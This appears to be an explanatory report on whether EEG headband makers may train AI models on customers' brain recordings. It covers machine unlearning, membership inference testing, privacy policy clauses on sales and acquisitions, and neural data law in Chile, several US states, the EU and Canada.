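NextSense makes the strongest promise. In the introduction to NextSense's privacy policy, Shure tells customers that they can view and delete their data at any time. The full policy adds "with certain exceptions" without listing them, but NextSense commits to answering requests within two weeks. Customers may want to ask whether deletion includes raw EEG and any de-identified copies.

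### What training leaves behind

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns a recording into a result, and training adjusts them. Suppose Emotiv had trained a model on 50,000 hours of EEG, the amount Interaxon used, and 200 of those hours came from Anna. Each time the training program processed part of her recordings, it changed many weights slightly. Other people's recordings then changed the same weights again, so no separate part of the model holds what it learned from Anna. If Emotiv later deletes her files, the weights don't change and the model works as before.

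Bradbury describes removing this influence afterwards as extremely difficult. Removing it may also matter less to Anna than deleting her recordings. She supplied only 0.4% of the training data, and a model trained without her would probably perform about as well, but her raw recordings can be analyzed again with better software or used to train the next model. Still, someone who never agreed to the training may reasonably object to a company profiting from the result, however small their share of the data.

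The small share also weakens the company's case for keeping her data. If 200 hours make almost no difference, the company loses little by leaving them out the next time it trains a model. It would lose more if half of all customers asked to leave.

### Retraining and machine unlearning

The surest way to remove Anna's influence is to discard the model and retrain from scratch on the other 49,800 hours. The company can do this only if it kept those recordings and knows which 200 hours to exclude. Retraining also takes about as much computing as the original training. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey of the field, considers full retraining impractical for many real applications because the computing and time required grow with the size of the dataset and the model.

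A company that already releases a new model each year doesn't have to retrain after every removal request. It can train the next model without the data of anyone who has asked to be removed since the last one. The old model would remain in use for a few months, but the extra cost would be small. A company could promise this in one sentence of its privacy policy, but Emotiv, Neurable, Neurosity and NextSense don't.

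Machine unlearning refers to methods that remove the influence of particular training data from a model. Exact methods still involve retraining, but they reduce the computation it takes. For example, a developer can train several smaller models on separate groups of customers and combine their results. When a customer leaves, the developer retrains only the model for that customer's group.

Approximate methods change the weights of the existing model directly. One approach is to estimate how the weights would have differed without Anna's recordings and adjust them by that amount. *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* (2025) sets the goal of producing a model as similar as possible to one retrained without the deleted data. A good method should also take less time than retraining and leave the model about as useful as before.

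These goals can conflict. A small adjustment may leave traces of Anna's influence, but a large one may damage what the model learned from others. The result is also hard to check, because ideally the developer would compare it with a fully retrained model, and they chose an approximate method to avoid building one.

*Not Every Subject Should Stay* (2026) made this comparison in experiments with a model that recognizes how engaged people are from recorded clips. The researchers removed all of the selected people's data and used a model retrained without it as the reference. A headband company should also aim to remove all of a person's data, since Anna's request covers the recordings from all her nights. But success with engagement clips doesn't show that the method would work on a brain foundation model.

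In EEG research, "unlearning" can also mean trying to make it harder to recognize people from their EEG. *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (Tai, 2026) cites work on this "identity unlearning". A company could succeed at this and still use a model trained on a user's recordings.

All of these removal methods require the company to know which recordings are Anna's. Once Emotiv has destroyed the link between Anna and her recordings, it cannot exclude them from the next model's training data or estimate their effect on the current model. If it has licensed the model or adapted it into other products, it would have to correct each copy.

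### Testing whether a model learned from someone

A membership inference test checks for signs that a model was trained on a particular person's data. It works because models often behave slightly differently on recordings they were trained on. If a model was trained to fill in hidden parts of a signal, as REVE was, a tester can hide parts of Anna's recording and measure how accurately the model reconstructs them. An unusually accurate reconstruction suggests that her data were in the training set.

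In *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) tried this and other tests on models trained on heart recordings. They set each test to wrongly flag about 1% of people whose data the model had not used. When testers could see only scores, such as the reconstruction error, the best test detected 83% of participants in one small dataset and 25% in the largest. When testers could also see embeddings, the lists of numbers a model computes from a recording, the best test detected all participants in two small datasets and 28% in the largest.

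Even these figures may be too high for a headband company's model. The people outside the training data came from other datasets, so the results may partly reflect differences in recording equipment rather than recognition of the person. Comparing customers who all used the same headband would avoid this problem.

A positive result could help Anna challenge a company that denied using her data. A negative result would prove little, because a test that detects 25% of participants would probably miss her even if the company had trained on her data. To run the test, she would need a copy of her recordings and access to the model, and most customers have neither.

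Tai tested whether someone could detect a person in the data used to train small EEG classifiers that use the output of foundation models. Scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.70, where 0.50 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The test doesn't show whether anyone could detect a person in the data used to pretrain the foundation models themselves.

The same study found that software could work out features of a recording's rhythms from its embeddings, even for people whose data had not been used to train the software. Tai did not reconstruct the raw signal or identify unknown people. But a company that erased Anna's raw recordings and kept their embeddings would still have information about her brain activity, so a deletion promise should cover embeddings too.

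Developers can also limit each person's influence before training starts. In one method that Sadiq and Toorani describe, the training program caps how much each example can change the model and then adds random noise. To protect Anna, the cap has to apply to all her data together. If a developer cuts 200 hours of her data into ten-second pieces, she supplies 72,000 examples, and their small effects could add up. The noise can also make the model less accurate, so a company would need to decide, before it knows who will leave, how much accuracy to give up.

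### Why a promise not to sell may not be enough

Another company can benefit from Anna's recordings in several ways, and only some of them involve buying a copy.

| Arrangement | What the other company receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of data | A copy of the recordings, in return for payment | NextSense says it "does not sell your personal data" |
| Sharing with a service provider | Access to data in order to do work for the headset maker | Neurosity uses outside companies to store data in the cloud |
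| Licence for a trained model | Use of the model, without the recordings | Neurable makes its technology available to developers of games and apps |
| Acquisition | Control of the archive, the accounts and any models | Neurosity may transfer personal information "as an asset" |

Almost every company needs service providers, and customers benefit when a specialist stores their data securely, but privacy policies differ in how specifically they limit what else providers may do with the data. Neurosity doesn't authorize its providers to use personal information for their own marketing "or other purposes", which would rule out training their own models on it. Emotiv promises appropriate safeguards for personal information in its 2025 policy but includes no equally specific restriction.

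A promise not to sell recordings, like a rule about sharing them, doesn't normally cover licensing a model trained on them. Neurable promises to ask users before disclosing their de-identified "Generated Data" to outsiders, and defines the term as data specific to the user, such as EEG and the metrics derived from it. A model trained on thousands of people is unlikely to fit that definition. If the technology Neurable provides to other developers includes such models, those developers can benefit from users' recordings without receiving any.

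A company that promises not to sell user data can still transfer the data in an acquisition without breaking that promise, because the buyer is paying for a business, even if the data are a large part of its value. In its policy, Neurosity promises not to sell personal information without consent "except as otherwise set out herein", and a later clause allows transfers in a merger, sale or bankruptcy. More than two-thirds of the companies that Science reviewed allow brain data to pass to a new owner.

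Under its 2024 health data policy, Neurable may disclose consumer health data to participants in negotiations and due diligence (the buyer's examination of the business). A potential buyer could therefore see customers' data and then decide not to buy the company. The policy doesn't limit the disclosure to summary statistics or a small sample, though either would usually be enough to judge the quality of an archive.

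NextSense's policy doesn't mention acquisitions. Read literally, its promise not to share identifiable data without an opt-in could prevent it from giving customer records to a company that buys only its assets. The promise offers less protection if someone buys NextSense itself, because the same legal company would still hold the data and its new owners could propose a new policy.

A transfer can be good for customers, who might otherwise lose both the app and years of sleep history if a headband maker failed. The most important question is whether the old limits still apply. Under Emotiv's policy, a buyer may use personal information "only as allowed in this Privacy Policy". That sentence doesn't cover EEG data, so the policy gives EEG data less protection after a sale than a customer's email address.

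Emotiv could fix this by adding EEG data to the sentence. It could also promise to tell customers about a sale in advance and give them time to delete their recordings. It now says only that it "may" notify them of a change in ownership.

### The sale of 23andMe

The bankruptcy of 23andMe, which sold DNA tests to the public, shows what can happen to a large collection of comparably sensitive data. The company had about 15 million customers when it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. The drug maker Regeneron first agreed to buy most of the business for $256 million, but TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, won a further round of bidding and paid $305 million. A group of US states had argued in court that the company needed each customer's express consent to sell their genetic data, but the judge approved the sale.

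TTAM agreed to follow the existing privacy policies and let customers delete their data. This was a fairly good outcome for people who still had accounts, although they had no say in whether a drug company or a nonprofit would get their DNA data. If Emotiv were sold under its 2025 policy, a former customer who had deleted her account would be in a weaker position, because the buyer could receive her recordings and she would have no account from which to request their deletion.

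## What the law requires

Emotiv's 2025 policy gave customers no right to have their EEG data erased, but a privacy policy can't remove rights that the law grants. Very few laws mention training AI on brain data, so customers' rights depend mostly on general rules about sensitive data, consent and using data for new purposes, and on whether those rules cover recordings from an EEG headband.

### The Chilean ruling against Emotiv

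In Chile, former senator Guido Girardi took Emotiv to court and won. He had campaigned for a 2021 constitutional amendment that requires legislators to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Girardi bought an Emotiv Insight headset, accepted the terms and recorded his brain activity. Emotiv stored the recordings in its cloud, and his free licence did not let him export them.

Girardi argued that this exposed him to hacking, re-identification and commercial reuse of his data. He also objected that Emotiv could keep the data for research after he closed his account. Emotiv replied that he had expressly accepted clear terms and had shown no actual harm. A lower court rejected his claim, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision on August 9, 2023.

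Chile's Supreme Court relied on the constitution's protection of mental integrity and privacy, and on a law that requires express consent for scientific research on people. It reasoned that a company needs separate consent to use data for research if it collected the data for another purpose, and that buying a device and accepting its terms doesn't provide that consent. It also held that the authorities should assess this kind of technology before companies sell it. The court ordered Emotiv to delete everything it had stored from Girardi's use of the headset, and told the health and customs authorities to examine the product.

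The reasoning on consent applies well to AI training, which is also a secondary use. But Chilean judgments bind only the parties, and this order covered one man's recordings and didn't require Emotiv to change or delete any model. Almost two years later, Emotiv's July 2025 policy still made agreeing to research part of accepting the licence agreement.

### Five US states with neural data laws

By mid-2026, five US states had passed laws on neural data, according to Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*. Delaware's legislature had also passed a neural data bill, but the governor had not yet signed it.

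| Law | Does it cover a headband recording? | What it requires for AI training | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1223, in force January 2025 | Yes, if linkable to a person | Customers can ask for limits, with exceptions | Privacy agency and attorney general |
| Colorado, HB 24-1058, in force August 2024 | Probably, if linkable to a person | Consent first, with an exception for internal research | Attorney general and district attorneys |
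| Connecticut, Public Act 25-113, in force July 2026 | Yes, if linkable to a person | Consent first | Attorney general |
| Montana, SB 163, in force October 2025 | Doubtful, unless the company also handles genetic data | Separate consent for uses beyond the main purpose | Attorney general |
| Vermont, H.814, signed May 2026 | In principle | No specific rule | Nobody |

California added neural data to its list of sensitive personal information, alongside genetic data and precise location. *SB 1223* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that made this change, gives EEG as an example of how to measure neural activity. Customers can tell a company to limit its use of sensitive information to what an average person would reasonably expect from the service. Until they do, this part of the law doesn't stop the company from training AI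 on their neural data.

A user's request to limit the use of their brain data may not stop a company from training AI on it. California's privacy act lets companies continue to use sensitive information to "improve, upgrade, or enhance" their own services and devices. A headband maker could rely on this exception if it trained a model only to make its sleep scores more accurate, but it would have a harder time doing so if it licensed the model to drug makers.

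An older rule in the same act may help customers more. Companies may use personal information only for the purpose they collected it for, or for another disclosed purpose that fits the context. A company whose policy never mentions AI training would have to argue that training was part of the original purpose. The act applies only to larger businesses, mainly those that have annual revenue above about $26 million or trade heavily in personal information, so it does not cover some headset makers.

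California also requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. A brain foundation model that only sorts sleep into stages doesn't generate content, so this rule probably doesn't cover it.

Connecticut's rules are the most demanding of the five. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 25-113* (2025) applies to companies that handle residents' sensitive data, however few customers they have, and it defines neural data broadly enough to include any EEG recording. A company needs consent before it processes such data, and accepting "general or broad terms of use" doesn't count. Customers must be able to revoke consent as easily as they gave it, and the company then has 15 days to stop processing their data. A licence agreement that covers the service, research and product improvement together, like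 Emotiv's in 2025, would be very hard to reconcile with these rules.

The act excludes de-identified data only if the data can't reasonably be used to infer information about an identifiable person, or be linked to that person or their device. Removing names alone doesn't meet this test. The company must also publicly commit not to re-identify anyone and require recipients by contract to do the same. Recordings stored under a code, like Emotiv's OwnerID, remain personal data as long as someone holds the key linking the code to a person.

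Connecticut requires companies to disclose in their privacy notices whether they use personal data to train "large language models". Read literally, this excludes brain foundation models, which learn from EEG instead of text. A headband maker could truthfully answer no even if it trained such a model on every recording it holds. It would still have to state why it processes personal data, but nobody has yet tested whether "improving our services" adequately describes AI training.

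The Montana Legislature's *SB 163* (2025) added brain data to a genetic privacy law that requires companies to get separate express consent before using data beyond a product's primary purpose. Companies also need a resident's consent to store the data outside the United States, which would matter for a Canadian company. But the law still defines a regulated "entity" as an organization that offers genetic tests or handles genetic data, and a company that sells only headbands does neither. The act's title and findings show that legislators meant to protect brain data, but a court might not extend the definition to such a company.

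The duties in Illinois SB 2994, a bill from early 2026, would apply to any organization that sells neurotechnology to consumers. Individuals could sue for at least $2,500 per negligent violation (Cooley, 2026).

Vermont's new law recognizes a right to "mental and neural data privacy", but Davis Wright Tremaine points out that it doesn't explain how people can exercise the right and has no means of enforcement. Vermont also passed a general privacy law that the attorney general will enforce from January 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts*. Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* reports that general privacy laws in Louisiana, Oklahoma and Alabama take effect in 2027.

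Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force since 2024, never mentions neural data but may give customers more power than most of these laws. It covers information that a company could link to a consumer and that identifies their health status, including measurements of bodily functions. It requires a separate privacy policy for such data, which helps explain why Neurable and Emotiv have one. Companies must disclose any additional purpose and get consent before using the data for it, and customers can sue. It is debatable whether an ordinary night's EEG identifies someone's health status, but a company that scores sleep and advertises its model for detecting cognitive decline would have trouble arguing that it doesn't.

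### Colorado and the claim that EEG identifies nobody

Colorado requires companies to get consent before processing sensitive data, but its definition of sensitive data has caused disagreement. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) added "biological data" to that definition. The bill defines this as measurements of the body, including its neural properties, that someone uses or intends to use "for identification purposes". Under the bill's next sentence, biological data "includes neural data".

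The Council of State Governments describes neural data as a subtype of biological data, which is subject to the identification test. If every subtype has to pass that test, Colorado's rule covers brain recordings only when a company uses them to identify people. Emotiv could then say that it needs no consent under this rule because it uses EEG to measure attention. Researchers have recognized people from recordings made with an Emotiv headset, but that wouldn't matter because the test depends on what a company uses the data for.

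According to the National Law Review, neural data does not have to be used for identification to meet the definition. This is the better reading because biological data already included measurements of neural properties used for identification, so the added sentence would have no effect if neural data had to meet the same requirement. Legislators also list neural data as a separate addition to sensitive data in the opening declaration, without mentioning identification.

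On this reading, a company that denies that EEG identifies anyone has to go further and argue that the recordings aren't personal data at all. Colorado's legislators, however, found that neural data "always contains sensitive information that may link the data" to a person. A court can use that finding to interpret the law, though the finding isn't itself a rule. Regardless of the finding, the argument would fail for a company that keeps a key linking recordings to accounts.

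Two other limits may matter more in practice. Colorado's privacy act doesn't restrict "internal research" to improve or develop products, if the processing is necessary and proportionate. A company could describe model training that way. The act also applies mainly to companies that handle data on at least 100,000 Colorado residents a year. Muse reported just over 200,000 users in total in 2024, so Interaxon might fall below the threshold unless visitors to its website make up the difference.

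### The Federal Trade Commission

Congress has passed no law on neural data. The proposed MIND Act would direct the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to study how companies collect and use data that can reveal thoughts and emotions. The bill would not itself require companies to get consent before training AI on this data. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reported in May 2026 that the bill had not advanced and probably wouldn't in an election year. If the bill doesn't pass by early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

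For now, the main federal rule is the FTC Act's ban on unfair or deceptive practices, which doesn't require companies to publish a privacy policy or delete data on request. Antonopoulos writes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule is also likely to apply to neural data. That rule covers breaches and unauthorized disclosure, however, and a company that trains a model on its own servers might not be disclosing the data to anyone.

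Under the FTC's long-standing policy, an omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision. In 2009, the agency charged the retailer Sears with deception because it disclosed its software's detailed tracking of people's browsing only deep in a long licence agreement. A company that mentions AI training only in a similar place could face the same objection, and one that doesn't mention it at all has less to cite in its defence.

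The FTC has also objected when companies change a policy and apply the new terms to data they already hold. In 2004, it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to rent out customers' information, did so anyway and then rewrote its policy. In 2023, it accused the DNA testing company 1Health of unfairly widening its data sharing for existing customers without notifying them or getting their consent. In nonbinding guidance in 2024, FTC staff warned that quietly amending a policy to permit AI training on data already collected could be unfair or deceptive.

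In several settlements, the FTC has required companies to destroy models as well as data. The closest example is Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. According to the FTC, Everalbum told users it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned it on, but it was on by default for most users. The company also used some of their photos to develop face recognition technology. In 2021, it agreed to delete the models it developed with users' photos, along with face embeddings from people who had not given express consent. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that its app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

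An order to delete the whole model avoids the technical difficulty of removing one person's influence from it. It is also a severe penalty if the company's product depends on the model. But these cases were settlements, so no court decided whether the FTC could have imposed the same terms on a company that contested the case. Everalbum had also made a specific promise to users, while many headset companies have said nothing about AI.

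### Europe's General Data Protection Regulation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies in Norway, where Anna lives, and to foreign companies that sell to people there. It treats data as personal if someone could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. A company that holds the key to pseudonymized recordings can easily identify the people they came from. Anna's recordings are therefore personal data for Emotiv while she has an account, however the company defines the term.

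Whether coded data are personal can depend on who holds them. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a dispute over comments that an EU banking authority had collected from shareholders and creditors of a failed bank. The authority replaced names with codes, kept the key and sent some comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that coded data aren't automatically personal for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. But the authority's duty to tell commenters about recipients depended on whether the authority itself could identify the commenters when it collected the data, and it could.

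An outside laboratory might therefore be able to treat Anna's coded EEG recording as anonymous, but Emotiv could not leave the recording out of its privacy policy just because the laboratory can't identify her. After she closes her account and Emotiv destroys the link between the code and her identity, whether the recording is anonymous depends on what else could identify her.

The GDPR gives stronger protection to health data, which it defines as personal data that reveal something about a person's physical or mental health. A company can use them only with explicit consent or under one of a few other exceptions, such as the one for certain kinds of scientific research. In October 2024, the Court of Justice read the definition broadly enough to include online orders for pharmacy medicines that need no prescription. If an order for allergy tablets is health data, a record of someone's sleep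 and brain activity probably is too, especially when the company looks for signs of illness in it. A company might still argue that an attention score recorded during a game is not health data.

If the recording is personal data but not health data, the company could try to rely on its "legitimate interests" instead of consent. It would have to weigh these against Anna's interests and let her object. It would also have to tell her before using the data for a new purpose. Whether it relies on consent or legitimate interests, the company breaks the rules on information if it trains AI on her data without telling her.

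National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Individuals can claim compensation. In December 2024, the EU's data protection board said that authorities could also order a company to erase an AI model it had developed unlawfully.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments that would make some AI training easier. One would write into the law that data aren't personal for an organization that can't reasonably identify anyone from them. This wouldn't help a headband maker that holds the key linking coded recordings to people, but it could make it easier to share those recordings with others. Another amendment would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop AI. A third would allow sensitive data to remain in a training set if the developer had tried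 to keep such data out, which would be little help to a headband maker that deliberately trains on EEG. The amendments need the approval of the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

*Governing neuro-AI*, published by the Commission's Ethics Advice Mechanism in September 2026, argues that rules about data are too narrow. It considers the whole system that collects brain data and turns them into AI products, including devices, models, cloud services and business practices. Rules about data alone leave a gap because a trained model can outlast the recordings. The advice isn't binding, and the advisers note that many of the capabilities they discuss are unevenly developed.

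### Canada's rules for Interaxon

Interaxon is based in Toronto, so the main law governing its commercial use of personal information is Canada's federal Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA). Like the GDPR, PIPEDA has no special rule for brain data. It covers information about an identifiable person. Canadian courts have interpreted this to mean information that creates a "serious possibility" of identifying someone, alone or combined with other information.

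Under PIPEDA, a company must identify its purposes by the time it collects information. Before using the information for a new purpose, it must name that purpose and get consent. Consent is valid only if it's reasonable to expect that customers understood what they were agreeing to and the possible consequences. Companies also can't make people accept unnecessary uses of their information to get a product.

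These duties fit AI training better than most of the American laws do, but PIPEDA's enforcement is weak. The federal Privacy Commissioner can investigate a complaint, publish findings and negotiate a compliance agreement, but can't impose a fine for undisclosed training. After an investigation, the complainant or the commissioner can ask the Federal Court to order changes or award damages. Quebec has a stricter law for people in the province, with fines of up to C$25 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

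### A company that trained first and changed its policy later

Bradbury reports that Interaxon revised its privacy policy only after it had trained its model. A company can't obtain consent for past training by revising its policy.

When Muse announced the trained model in March 2025, Colorado's law had been in force for seven months and California's for less than three. Connecticut's and Montana's laws hadn't taken effect, so they came too late to cover the model's training. The training could have violated Colorado's or California's law only if it took place after that law took effect and used recordings from that state's residents.

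PIPEDA and the GDPR already applied, and both require a company to tell people about a new purpose before using their data for it. Interaxon could respond that the recordings were already anonymous, or that the model improved the service, though the second argument is weak for uses such as clinical trials. All the recordings might also have come from people who had agreed to share them for research. A regulator would then have to decide whether "research" was clear enough to cover a commercial model.

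In the United States, the FTC would have a weaker case than it had against Everalbum, because no one has reported that Interaxon promised not to train AI. The agency would need to show that Interaxon's silence alone misled customers about something important. Kumentas's statement that users should be explicitly informed would help the agency's case. Interaxon could reply that it had announced the model publicly, but few customers look for privacy terms in a press release.

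Training another model on old recordings raises a separate problem. Connecticut requires a company that makes a retroactive material change to notify affected customers and give them a reasonable opportunity to withdraw consent to materially different uses of data it already holds. The company also needs valid consent to use sensitive data at all. The safest course would be to ask each customer for consent in the app and leave out the recordings of anyone who doesn't answer.

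No complaint, official inquiry or lawsuit over the training appears to have become public by early December 2026. That is weak evidence about whether the training was lawful, because regulators often investigate in private and the story was only a few weeks old.

### Whether brain data needs special rules

Technology companies have argued that special rules for brain data cover too much. TechNet, a trade association, opposed California's bill because it included the peripheral nervous system, the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. TechNet warned that a record of mouse movements might count as neural data because moving a mouse depends on nerves in the hand, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis. Data from car safety systems that watch a driver's eyes for signs of fatigue might also count.

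The committee responded by excluding information that a company infers from "nonneural" sources, such as pupil size, movement and breathing. This resolves the examples of the mouse and the tired driver. A wristband that measures electrical signals in the muscles is still a difficult case, because it comes much closer to recording nerve activity. Connecticut avoided the issue by covering only the central nervous system. EEG headbands fall within either definition, so this objection is not a reason to exclude them.

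TechNet also argued that the fear of mind reading is exaggerated, since many scientists doubt that brain recordings will ever reveal complex thoughts. This is a reasonable reply to some of the bill's supporters, who called the mind the last refuge of privacy. But a recording can be sensitive without revealing thoughts, since it may show signs of illness.

A harder objection is that the law shouldn't single out one kind of sensor. A company can learn about someone's stress or sleep from their heart rate, eye movements or typing, so a rule for EEG alone might push it toward those sources. Magee and colleagues accept much of this objection and conclude that the law should protect information about mental states whichever device it comes from. Their approach is fairer to companies that use EEG but harder for a regulator to apply, because it depends on what a company infers from the data as well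 as how it recorded them.

Some lawyers see no need for new human rights for the brain, because they think existing rights to privacy and freedom of thought protect it. The Chilean judges had a special constitutional clause, but they also relied on ordinary rules about privacy and consent to research. In Connecticut and Europe, too, most of the requirements for AI training come from such ordinary rules. Naming neural data in a statute still helps customers, who no longer have to prove that their brainwaves are health data before asking for the stronger protection.

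Companies also complain about having to follow different rules in each state, and small headset makers have few lawyers to handle them. A single federal law would solve this, but the MIND Act would only begin with a study. In the meantime, a company could adopt Connecticut's consent rules for all its American customers. It might lose some training data, and the loss would be significant if most people ignored the consent request.

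Davis Wright Tremaine discusses a different approach, in which companies would owe their users a duty of loyalty, much as a lawyer does to a client. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed such a duty for digital companies. It would apply even if customers had clicked "I agree", so a headset maker couldn't justify a harmful use of brain data by pointing to its terms. Lina Khan and David Pozen object that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, who may profit from practices users would want to prevent.
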